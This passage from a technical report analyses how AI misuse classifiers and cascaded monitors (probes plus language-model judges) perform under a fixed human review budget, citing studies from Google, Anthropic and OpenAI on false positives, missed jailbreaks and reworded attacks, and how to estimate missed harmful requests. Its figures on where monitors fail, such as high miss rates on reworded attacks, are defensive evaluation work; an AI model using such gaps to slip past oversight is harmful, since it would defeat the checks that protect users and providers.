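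The capture rate collapses when the false positive limit forces the threshold well above a model's default. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, another model in the comparison, flags 4.8% of safe requests by default, which is already within the 5% limit, and it captures about 66% of harmful requests either way. When it judges the AI's responses instead, it flags 10.1% of safe ones by default, and its capture rate drops from 67.4% under the 10% limit to 35.4% under the 5% limit. Every model in the comparison flags at least 4.8% of safe requests by default, and even 4.8% is about a hundred times the false positive rate at which the running example's team works.

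In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) traced how the overconfidence arises. They trained a version of the language model Llama to judge whether text is safe, then tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy but cut its capture rate from 40.0% to 13.8% at a false positive rate of 1%. They also interrupted models partway through their reasoning and recorded the score each model would have given at that point. In one case, the score of a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

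However, reducing reasoning doesn't reliably improve capture. In tests by Ovalle and colleagues, a lower effort setting raised DeepSeek's capture under the 5% limit from 46.6% to 55.1% but reduced GLM-5.3-Flash's from 51.2% to 41.2%. Chegini and colleagues found a task where reasoning helped even at a 1% false positive rate. QwQ-32B had to spot answers about Covid-19 that their source documents didn't support, and it captured 70.6% of them with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised capture to 79.2%. With reasoning, the model's default false positive rate on this task was only 2.4%, so the threshold didn't have to rise far to reach 1%.

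### What ties do to a queue

A classifier gives no order to items with identical scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that these ties limit how low the false positive rate can go. If 1% of harmless items get the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 1%.

Suppose this happens in the running example, and 80 of the 100 harmful requests also get the top score. Then 10,079 requests tie for first place, and a threshold can flag either all of them or none. Reviewers who pick 500 of them at random would find about four harmful ones. If the software instead lists tied requests by time of arrival, reviewers would read only those from the first hour or two of the day, and anyone who noticed the pattern could exploit it.

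Ovalle and colleagues keep tied requests together in their tests, so the order in which the software sorts them can't affect the result. A threshold includes either all of a tied group or none of it. This is cautious, since a team with room for only part of a group could still review that part.

Models produce many more ties when they state their confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a figure between 0 and 100 and compared it with the probability the model gave to its verdict. Without reasoning, the average capture rate at a 1% false positive rate was 10.0% with the stated figure and 30.6% with the probability. On five of the nine datasets, the stated figure captured nothing. The two scores still usually ranked items similarly overall, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues suspect that the stated figures are too coarse for a precise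 threshold. A provider that builds a queue from a language model's judgments should use the verdict probabilities where it can, and store them without rounding.

### From a 5% limit to 500 reviews

Ovalle and colleagues describe their 5% limit as a comparison "under a fixed review budget". That limit would suit a team that can read 500 of 10,000 conversations. In the running example, 5% of the harmless requests is about 50,000 a day, a hundred times the budget. Iris Content Guard would flag these and 79 harmful requests, for a precision of about 0.16%.

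The staff would read only the 500 highest-scored of those 50,000, and the benchmark is too small to show how many harmful requests they would find. It has 1,716 safe requests, so the lowest nonzero false positive rate it can measure is 1/1,716, or 0.058%. At that rate, the running example would have 583 false alarms a day, which is more than the entire budget. The running example's team works at 0.044%, which falls between zero and one false alarm on the benchmark. The benchmark's responses allow a slightly finer measurement because 3,298 of them are safe. Each false alarm among them corresponds to 303 a day, so the budget has room for one but not two.

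At the team's threshold, the budget allows 440 false alarms from the day's 999,900 safe requests, or about one in every 2,300. A test with 2,300 safe requests would therefore produce one false alarm on average, but a single false alarm depends too much on chance to set a threshold. A test should aim for at least ten, which takes about 23,000 safe requests, though even ten leave a wide confidence interval. A hundred would take about 230,000.

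A provider can collect 23,000 safe requests without labelling every one. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 23,000 live requests contains only two or three harmful ones. The provider can score the whole sample and have staff read just the few dozen highest-scoring requests to remove any harmful ones. The tenth-highest score among the remaining requests is a rough estimate of the threshold that about 440 harmless requests a day would reach. Applying that threshold to a separate set of known harmful requests gives the capture rate.

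Extrapolating from a system's two benchmark results to the review budget relies almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, because neither result is close to the budget. When fitted to Iris Content Guard's results at 5% and 10%, the bell-curve model from the section on ROC curves predicts that 500 reviews would find about 14 of the 100 harmful requests. If the capture rate at 5% had been one percentage point lower or higher, the prediction would have been about 10 or about 18. For DeepSeek, the same method predicts that reviewers would find practically nothing, because the curve through its two results is so steep.

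### Redrawing a benchmark curve

When a test set is large enough, the provider can redraw its curve for live traffic using the formula for x from the section on capture-rate curves. The formula combines each threshold's capture rate and false positive rate on the test with the live base rate. Multiplying x by N gives the number of reviews each threshold would require, so the provider can find the capture rate at its budget. For Iris Content Guard, the threshold for the 5% limit flags 39% of benchmark requests but only 5% of live traffic.

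*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a test set much closer to real conditions, with 3.56% of its 6,998 exchanges harmful. The best classifier, a version of Llama Guard given further training, captured 87.6% of the harmful exchanges with a precision of 74.9%. That works out to about 73 false alarms among 6,749 safe exchanges, a false positive rate of 1.1%. At that rate, the running example would have about 10,800 false alarms a day and a precision of 0.8%.

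Low precision can have causes other than a low base rate. Before the extra training, Llama Guard had a precision of 5.2% on this test when it judged from the prompt alone. Combined with its capture rate of 73.1%, this implies that it flagged about 49% of the safe exchanges, so its precision would have been only 60% even on a balanced set. Mishra and colleagues count an exchange as harmful only if the AI complies with a malicious request. About half of their prompts were malicious, but the AI models usually gave safe responses. Many of the "false alarms" were therefore probably malicious prompts that a review team might want to read.

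*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checks the calculation on real data. It reports one detector's precision on two pools, 100% where every item was positive and 91% where 82% were. On a third pool, where 10.5% of items were positive, precision was 18.3%, so the average of the first two, 95.5%, would have been far too high an estimate. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the third pool. That prediction used the capture rate measured on the same pool, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not show that a capture rate carries over from one pool to another.

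### When the test requests differ from live ones

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that the capture rate and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate, so a benchmark curve can be redrawn for the base rate of live traffic. But redrawing changes only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests. It assumes that scores within each group are distributed as they are in live traffic, and researchers usually build benchmarks in ways that violate this assumption.

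Ovalle and colleagues sorted their requests into four types: clearly harmless, borderline harmless, borderline harmful, and clearly harmful. The borderline harmless requests are hard negatives, which often score high because they resemble harmful requests. If a benchmark has a larger share of them than live traffic does, its false positive rate is too high and the redrawn curve is too pessimistic. Clearly harmful requests are easy to catch, so having too many of them makes the capture rate too high and the curve too optimistic.

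A benchmark can overstate the false-alarm workload and the capture rate by different amounts. Suppose half of the benchmark's 1,716 safe requests are in the gray area and produce all 85 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 9.9% for that half. If only 1% of harmless live requests are in the gray area, the classifier would raise about 990 false alarms a day rather than 50,000. Suppose also that half of the benchmark's harmful requests are blatant, and that the classifier captures 95% of those and 62% of the others, which gives the reported average of 78.6%. If only a tenth of harmful live requests are blatant, the capture rate would be about 65%. The benchmark results would then overstate the workload by a factor of fifty and the capture rate by about a fifth.

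Results from *SITO* support the same conclusion. The service wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless messages that differed from a harmful one by only a few edits, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics, and none of 99 unrelated everyday messages. It caught 93.6% of overt harmful cases and 88.2% of subtle ones. *SITO* describes its false positive rates as too high for ordinary traffic but too low for platforms where people mostly discuss money, dating or games.

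Language models wrote all of the cases in *SITO*, and the share of harmful cases the service caught varied with the model that wrote them. It caught 93.6% of those by Claude and 89.5% of those by Gemini, the two models that wrote most of the set, but only 19 of 28 (67.9%) by a third model, Qwen. Live traffic may also have a different mix of harms from the benchmark. Under the 5% limit, Iris Content Guard captured 88.3% of requests related to grooming and coercive control but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where three other models did better. For a provider mainly worried about chemical weapons, 61.1% is more relevant than the average of 78.6%.

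Templates can make both malicious and benign test items too easy to classify. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector, CASCADE, which looks for text meant to hijack an AI system's instructions. About two thirds of their 5,000 test items consisted of a text inside one of five fixed frames. Putting a text in a frame lowered the false positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised the capture rate from 86.0% to 98.0%. Each frame appeared with only one of the two labels, so a rule based only on the frame captured 73% of malicious items with no false positives, an advantage that redrawing the curve cannot remove.

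*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows when reweighting can restore precision in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the mix of cases changed, precision at the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of cases. Reweighting couldn't help when the inputs looked the same but the correct answers had changed, as might happen if criminals adopted an ordinary phrase as code. Restoring precision then required fresh labels, and for larger changes the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether. Ovalle and colleagues likewise advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

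### How F1 changes with the base rate

F1 also needs converting, since it includes precision. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes out the dependence, which in this report's terms is

F1 = 2 × capture rate / (1 + capture rate + false positive rate × (1 − π)/π)

As π falls, the last term grows and false alarms dominate. At their default thresholds, Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek would have F1 scores of about 0.16% and 0.20% in the running example. DeepSeek now scores higher because it flags fewer safe requests. It overtakes Iris when the harmful share falls below about 41%, close to the benchmark's 46%. Which model has the higher F1 therefore depends on how many harmful requests Reflection chose to include. Neither of these live F1 scores helps a team with 500 reviews, since each model would flag more than 86,000 requests a day at its default threshold.

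Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks safety classifiers by their average F1 over three test sets. About 7% of prompts are toxic in one set, ToxicChat, and 44% are unsafe in another, XSTest. A classifier that captured 90% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 70% on ToxicChat and 92% on XSTest, so the average F1 doesn't describe performance at any particular base rate. Artificial Analysis also reports the capture rate and the share of safe content allowed, which readers can use to calculate F1 at their own base rate. It produced the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers.

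*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes calculating precision and F1 as if every test set had the same reference ratio of positive to negative cases. This makes scores from different test sets easier to compare, but each score still applies to only one threshold. If that threshold flags far more requests than the staff can read, F1 doesn't measure what they will find, even when the reference ratio is set to the live base rate.

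### Three ways of reporting in 2026

Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. They report the capture rate at a false positive rate of at most 10%, reasoning that review capacity determines how many false alarms a provider can handle. They define the limit as a share of harmless traffic because a provider can then set it from the scores of harmless cases alone, without knowing how common misuse is. When misuse is rare, nearly everything flagged is harmless, so a limit on false alarms is almost the same as a limit on reviews.

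This reasoning fits the running example well, but the 10% doesn't, because reviewing 10% of harmless traffic would mean about 100,000 reviews a day. Pramod and colleagues count whole records of an AI agent's work rather than single requests, so a provider would have fewer items to score. But 500 reviews would cover 10% of the harmless records only if there were about 5,000 of them a day. Pramod and colleagues also mention earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues that allowed 2%, which would still mean 20,000 reviews a day in the running example.

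*SITO* reports precision at assumed base rates. In three of its six categories, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases, so the estimated precision was 100% at any base rate. With so few cases, however, the true false positive rate could still be 3.2%. *SITO* therefore also reports a cautious precision estimate, based on the lowest plausible capture rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. For messages about gambling harm, this estimate is 20% at a base rate of 1%. At the running example's base rate, the same calculation gives about 0.24%. A company engaged by the service's vendor paid for the study, but the vendor had no editorial control.

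Precision at an assumed base rate still measures a yes-or-no decision rather than a ranking. On the English gambling cases, the service's recommended action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. But its risk score ranked every harmful case above every harmless one, so a team reading in score order would have found all the harmful cases before reaching a harmless one.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report how many items CASCADE refers for human review. The system can allow an item, block it or refer it. Without its optional language-model check, it referred 68.5% of all items and blocked only 1%. The usual four counts (true and false positives and negatives) include both referrals and blocks as detections. They gave a capture rate of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 11.7%, but didn't show how many items needed review. Adding the check cut referrals to 38.6% by blocking 1,492 items that would otherwise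 have gone to reviewers, but the four counts stayed the same.

The 68.5% depends on the base rate, because 70% of the test items were malicious. CASCADE without the check referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless items, or about 10%. At the running example's base rate, it would refer about 10% of traffic, or 102,000 requests a day. With the check, referrals would fall to about 70,000 a day, but the system would also block about 47,000 harmless requests without anyone reading them.

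## How do several automated filters combine before a person looks?

So far this report has assumed that a single classifier scores every request. Large language models can judge requests better than small classifiers, but running them on a million requests a day is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost. Providers therefore often use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier scores every request and a larger model rescores only those that look suspicious.

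The low-compute classifier may be a small language model or a probe. A probe reads activations, the numbers that the model answering the user computes internally as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so the probe needs very little extra compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to put such a probe in front of a language-model monitor.

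In the running example, a cascade could work like this:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or small classifier | All 1,000,000 requests | A first score for each; the top 10,000 go on |
| Larger model | Those 10,000 requests | A second score for each; the top 500 go on |
| Reviewers | Those 500 requests | A decision on each |

### The ceiling set by the first stage

Suppose the first stage is the middle one of the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99, whose harmful and harmless scores have the same spread. Its top 10,000 requests contain about 83 of the 100 harmful ones, so the base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.83%. The other 17 never reach the larger model, so reviewers could find at most about 83% of the harmful requests even if that model were perfect.

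Suppose the larger model puts 60 of the 83 in its top 500. Its capture rate on the requests it receives is 72%, and the capture rate of the whole cascade is 0.83 × 0.72, or 60%. Multiplying works because the 72% is measured only on requests that the first stage passed.

The larger model can raise 440 false alarms among 9,917 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 4.4%. A single classifier would need a rate of 0.044%. A few thousand harmless requests are enough to measure a rate of 4.4% if they come from the traffic that the first stage passes.

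Passing more requests raises the ceiling but gives the larger model more to read:

| Requests passed | Share of traffic | Harmful requests among them | Base rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 57 | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 83 | 0.83% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 95 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 98 | 0.10% |

### Why the second model's AUC falls

Suppose the larger model also has an AUC of 0.99 on all traffic. If the provider measures it again on only the 10,000 requests that the first stage passed, the AUC will probably be lower. In full traffic, most of the pairs that the AUC counts contain a harmful request and something like a recipe request, which is easy to rank lower. The first stage has removed most of these easy requests, so the remaining pairs are harder to rank. In an earlier example, adding everyday requests had the opposite effect and raised an AUC from 0.80 to 0.998.

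How far the AUC falls depends on whether the two models give high scores to the same harmless requests. The table uses the bell-curve assumptions from the section on ROC curves and gives both models an AUC of 0.99 on all traffic. The correlation is between the two models' scores for requests with the same label, harmful or harmless.

| Correlation between the scores | Larger model's AUC on passed requests | Harmful requests found in 500 reviews |
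|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 61 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 51 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 49 |

With no correlation, the AUC stays at 0.99, because the larger model scores the harmless requests that the first stage wrongly flagged no higher, on average, than other harmless requests. With a correlation of 1, the larger model ranks the requests in the same order as the first stage, so reviewers find the same 49 harmful requests as they would without the larger model.

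An AUC measured on filtered traffic is not comparable with one measured on all traffic. The second stage's AUC on filtered traffic can also fall when the provider improves the first stage, because a better filter leaves harder cases. A provider choosing between two candidates for the second stage should test both on the same set of requests that the first stage passes on.

False positive rates also change with the traffic. Kramár and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier for cyberattack requests, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report a similar gap for a probe made by Reflection, which at one threshold flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.44% of the harmless records in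 a difficult test set.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Developers usually test each stage separately. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security weaknesses, explains when the results can be multiplied. If two stages err independently among requests with the same true label, the cascade's capture rate is the product of their capture rates, and its false positive rate is the product of their false positive rates.

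At one threshold, the larger model in the example captures 94% of all harmful requests and flags 4.25% of all harmless ones. Multiplying 94% by the first stage's 83% gives a combined capture rate of 78%. The expected number of false alarms is 4.25% of 9,917, or about 422, so the queue should just fit into 500 reviews.

If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, however, the larger model flags about a third of the harmless requests that the first stage passes on, or roughly 3,300. At this threshold the cascade captures slightly more harmful requests than the product predicts, 80 rather than 78, because those the first stage catches also tend to be easier for the larger model to catch. But the queue is now almost seven times the 500 requests that reviewers can manage, and raising the threshold to meet that limit reduces the number of harmful requests captured to 61. The product overestimates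 how many harmful requests are captured under a fixed review budget because it underestimates the false alarms.

*Agentic Security* warns that two stages that use the same model family and differ only in their prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends a second stage that comes from another provider, uses another kind of evidence, or applies a fixed rule to something the first model can't fake. Similarly, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the company trains the model to respond safely to biology requests, separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards".

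Probes may help because they use different evidence from a model that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempts to get weapons information and found that a probe's scores correlated less with a separate language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and it used less compute.

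Averaging the two stages' scores also keeps information from the first stage that is lost when the second stage ranks requests only by its own score. With a correlation of 0.5, ranking the 10,000 passed requests by the average of both scores would raise the number of harmful requests found from 61 to about 67. Without averaging, passing more requests can reduce the number found. If the first stage passed 50,000, the ceiling would rise to 95, but reviewers would find only about 55, because the larger model would rank highly some harmless requests that the first stage had correctly ranked low.

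Published capture rates for separate stages may be for different tasks. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent describes a first stage that detects whether content is about biology and a second that decides whether it is dangerous. The first stage captured 96.0% of biology content in a test set resembling live traffic. The second captured 83.8% of dangerous content in a set of cases chosen to be hard, including some that an earlier version had missed. Multiplying the two rates gives 80%, which isn't an estimate of how much dangerous content the system catches, because the second rate would probably be higher on typical cases and the first covers all biology content, most of which may be harmless.

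### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model, with one set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe they selected for further tests averages its evidence over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. This keeps a short harmful passage from being averaged away in a very long prompt.

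Their cascade has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts that score between the two go to a language model, which makes the decision. The cascade in the running example instead sends every high-scoring request to the larger model, including those with the highest scores.

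The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each working alone, had these error rates:

| Type of traffic | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | Flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | Flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack prompts | Missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
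| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks reworded to avoid detection | Missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Neither the probe nor Flash is better on every type of input, which is why a combination can beat both. Kramár and colleagues averaged the errors, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. A cascade of the two scored lower than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and most overlap.

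The share of prompts that the language model has to process is less clear. For the cascade with the lowest error, the main text gives 8% and an appendix gives about 3%. If those prompts were of average length, processing either share would cost more than a fiftieth of running Flash on every prompt, so the cost figure may come from a different setting.

Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, did worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost. A larger model wasn't always better in the tests by Alfano and colleagues either. Their specialized probe detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, detected 72.7%. If Kimi K3 could overrule the probe at those thresholds, the cascade could detect at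 most 72.7%.

A first stage can also miss most of the harmful requests of one type. Another of Google's probes, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of attack requests in very long ones. If a provider used it as a first-stage filter at the same threshold, the whole system could catch at most 12% of such requests, however good the second stage was. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the misses to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

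The Gemini cascade makes yes-or-no decisions, so it would need changes before it could supply a review queue. Flash's false positive rate of 0.3% on ordinary prompts would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day in the running example, six times the review budget. Flash also returned only a verdict, so reviewers would not know which flagged requests to read first unless the provider ranked them by verdict probability.

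### Anthropic's cheaper cascades

Cunningham and colleagues describe an early version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers in which a small language model screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger model that cost three times as much to run per request. Because the small model read every request, it accounted for about 77% of the total cost.

Replacing the small language model with a probe removed most of that computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, the second stage would rescore 55,000 and the system would flag 500, which happens to match the review budget in the running example. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new cascade adds roughly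 1% to computation when monitoring Claude Opus 4.0. It needed about an eighth of the computing power of the earlier cascade.

Anthropic explains that the first stage can tolerate more false positives because it sends requests on for a closer look instead of refusing them. In the example, the first stage would rank about 95 of the 100 harmful requests in its top 55,000. Anthropic's flag rates aren't enough to tell whether its own probe does as well.

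A cascade can take more computing power than this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one that monitors the company's own models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing. Probes check every token the models produce, and anything they flag goes to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. Staff receive an alert if a serious violation seems likely. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

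### The curve to report

A provider should plot one capture-rate curve for the whole cascade against the number of human reviews. The requests that the first stage passed on come first, ranked by final score, and the rest follow, ranked by first-stage score. The table gives points on this curve for the example with a correlation of 0.5, where the larger model's score alone determines the order of the requests passed on.

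| Human reviews a day | Captured by the first stage alone | Captured by the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 38% |
| 500 | 49% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 66% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 83% |

A curve drawn only from the passed requests would show 73% at 500 reviews, because it would divide 61 by 83 instead of by 100. To avoid this, the provider can run a set of known harmful requests through every stage at the live settings and count how many score high enough to reach the reviewers. The set should not come only from cases the cascade once flagged, since that would hide the harmful requests that the first stage misses. If another model labeled the requests, the provider also needs to check those labels.

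The provider should report the ceiling next to the curve, because it shows which stage keeps harmful requests from reaching reviewers. In the example, 39 harmful requests a day never reach a reviewer. The first stage discards 17 of them, and the larger model ranks the other 22 below the top 500. A better second model could recover those 22, but the provider can recover the 17 only by improving the first stage or letting it pass more requests.

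## How can missed harmful requests be counted when almost nothing is labelled?

To calculate the capture rate, the provider needs the total number of harmful requests in the traffic. The running example has assumed a total of 100, but in practice the provider doesn't know the total, because nobody reads the 999,500 requests below the top 500. Suppose the provider uses the middle one of the three classifiers with an AUC of 0.99, which puts 49 harmful requests in the top 500. If the provider calculates the capture rate from reviewed requests alone, it gets 49 out of 49, or 100%, and it would also get 100% with a classifier that found only three.

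Medical researchers call this error verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

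In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that assumes patients with the same scan result are equally likely to be ill whether or not they had a biopsy. Applying the illness rates among biopsied patients to everyone scanned gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 ill patients with an abnormal scan and 400 × 5/40 = 50 with a normal one. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had unrecognized verification bias.

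Lenders have the reverse problem. Their labels come from the applicants who looked safest, because they don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that testing a credit score only on accepted applicants overestimates its performance. They were able to avoid this with a rare dataset of loans that a lender had approved at random. Kraft, Kroisandt and Müller, in *Redesigning ratings*, estimate bounds for the accuracy ratio and the AUC when a bank has stored only accepted applications. An AI provider can likewise pay for labels on randomly chosen requests or report a range.

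### A random sample of the unread requests

Suppose the provider draws 10,000 of the unread requests at random and has staff label them, which takes as much work as 20 days of normal review. The 999,500 unread requests include 51 harmful ones, so the sample contains 0.51 of them on average. Each harmful request that staff find in the sample counts as an estimated 100 or so in the unread traffic.

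| Harmful requests in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 31% | 100 | 33% |
| 2 | 8% | 200 | 20% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 300 or more | 14% or less |

No sample of this size can produce the true capture rate of 49%, and the estimates average 72%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes the same upward bias in legal document review, where lawyers search large collections for documents relevant to a case and have to estimate how many they missed. In one example, the true recall is 25%, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 31%.

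Webber also points out that people who check their own search and report only the estimate have a perverse incentive to take a smaller sample, because it is less likely to include a missed document. If the AI provider labelled 1,000 unread requests instead of 10,000, it would find no harmful ones 95% of the time and could report a capture rate of 100%.

A random sample of unread requests sets an upper limit on the misses even if it contains no harmful requests. If a share p of the unread requests is harmful, the probability that a random sample of n contains none is about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is 3, so the 95% upper limit for p is 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a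 side effect that nobody saw in a trial.

If the provider finds no harmful requests in a sample of 10,000, it could still have missed up to 3/10,000 × 999,500, or about 300. The capture rate could then be anywhere from 49/349, or 14%, to 100%.

A precise estimate takes far more labels. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calculates that estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, finding that many means labelling about 38,500. At the running example's base rate, it would mean labelling about 3.85 million requests, which would take about 21 years at 500 a day.

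Grossman and Cormack (2021) write in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that sellers of legal search software often understate the margin of error in their recall estimates. The sellers describe random samples of 385 and 2,400 documents as having margins of error of 5% and 2%. Those margins apply to estimates of a share of all documents, but recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in the sample, and there may be very few of them. Grossman and Cormack put the real margin for recall at several times the stated one.

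### Sampling by score

The classifier's scores can show the provider where to look for misses. In stratified sampling, the provider divides the unread requests into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band and scales up the results separately. If a band has N_s requests and staff find r_s harmful ones among the n_s they label, then

estimated misses = sum over all bands of N_s × r_s / n_s

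Suppose the provider splits its 10,000 labels equally between two bands. The third column shows the true numbers, which the provider doesn't know.

| Ranks | Requests | Harmful | Labels | Average finds | Misses represented by each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 to 10,000 | 9,500 | 34 | 5,000 | 18 | 1.9 |
| 10,001 to 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 17 | 5,000 | 0.09 | 198 |

If staff find 18 harmful requests in the upper band and none in the lower, the provider estimates 34 misses, plus or minus about 11. The estimated capture rate is 49/(49 + 34), or 59%. This is much closer to the true 49% than any estimate the simple random sample could give, and most samples from the two bands would produce a similar figure.

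The number of misses in the lower band remains almost unknown. The sample from that band contains no harmful requests 92% of the time, and the rule of three then allows up to 594 misses, which would make the capture rate as low as 7%. If staff find one harmful request in the sample, the estimate rises by 198 misses and the capture rate falls to 17%. Cronin and Vickers describe the same instability in medicine. In one study of a cervical cancer test, the estimated share of cases caught was 100% after correction for verification bias, but a single missed case among the patients checked would have reduced it to 70%.

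To bring the upper limit down to 17, the provider would have to sample about 175,000 requests from the lower band and find no harmful ones. A sample that large would contain three harmful requests on average, so this would rarely happen. Labelling it would take the whole team almost a year. If the provider set aside 50 of its 500 daily reviews for the task, it would miss about one more harmful request a day, because it would no longer review the end of the queue. The labelling would then take almost ten years, and both the traffic and the classifier would have changed by the time it was finished.

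*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends stratified sampling to platforms that must report on their automated moderation under EU law. The paper tests it on 1.7 million news comments with a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. The best version of the method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias its estimates, because people decide every label.

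The saving may be smaller for misuse. In the test by Wei and colleagues, 4.1% of the comments that passed the filter were toxic, about 800 times the harmful share of the unread requests here. They found that adding bands doesn't help when violations are rarer, because each band then has too few labels to show where more labelling would be most useful.

Pinterest gives each post its own probability of selection instead of using bands, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The probability rises with both the post's views and its risk score. Pinterest then weights each sampled post by the inverse of that probability to correct for the overrepresentation of risky posts. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor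 of 6 to 11.

But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting posts in proportion to their score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because low-scoring posts then enter the sample so rarely that each one gets a very large weight.

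The people who label the sample also shouldn't know which requests the classifier ranked low, because a reviewer who expects unflagged requests to be harmless may overlook the few that aren't. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know earlier decisions to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. The provider can reduce this bias by hiding the scores and mixing in requests from the top 500.

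### Labels written by a model

A language model could label all 990,000 requests in the lower band. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, it would produce about 990 false hits and at most 17 real ones.

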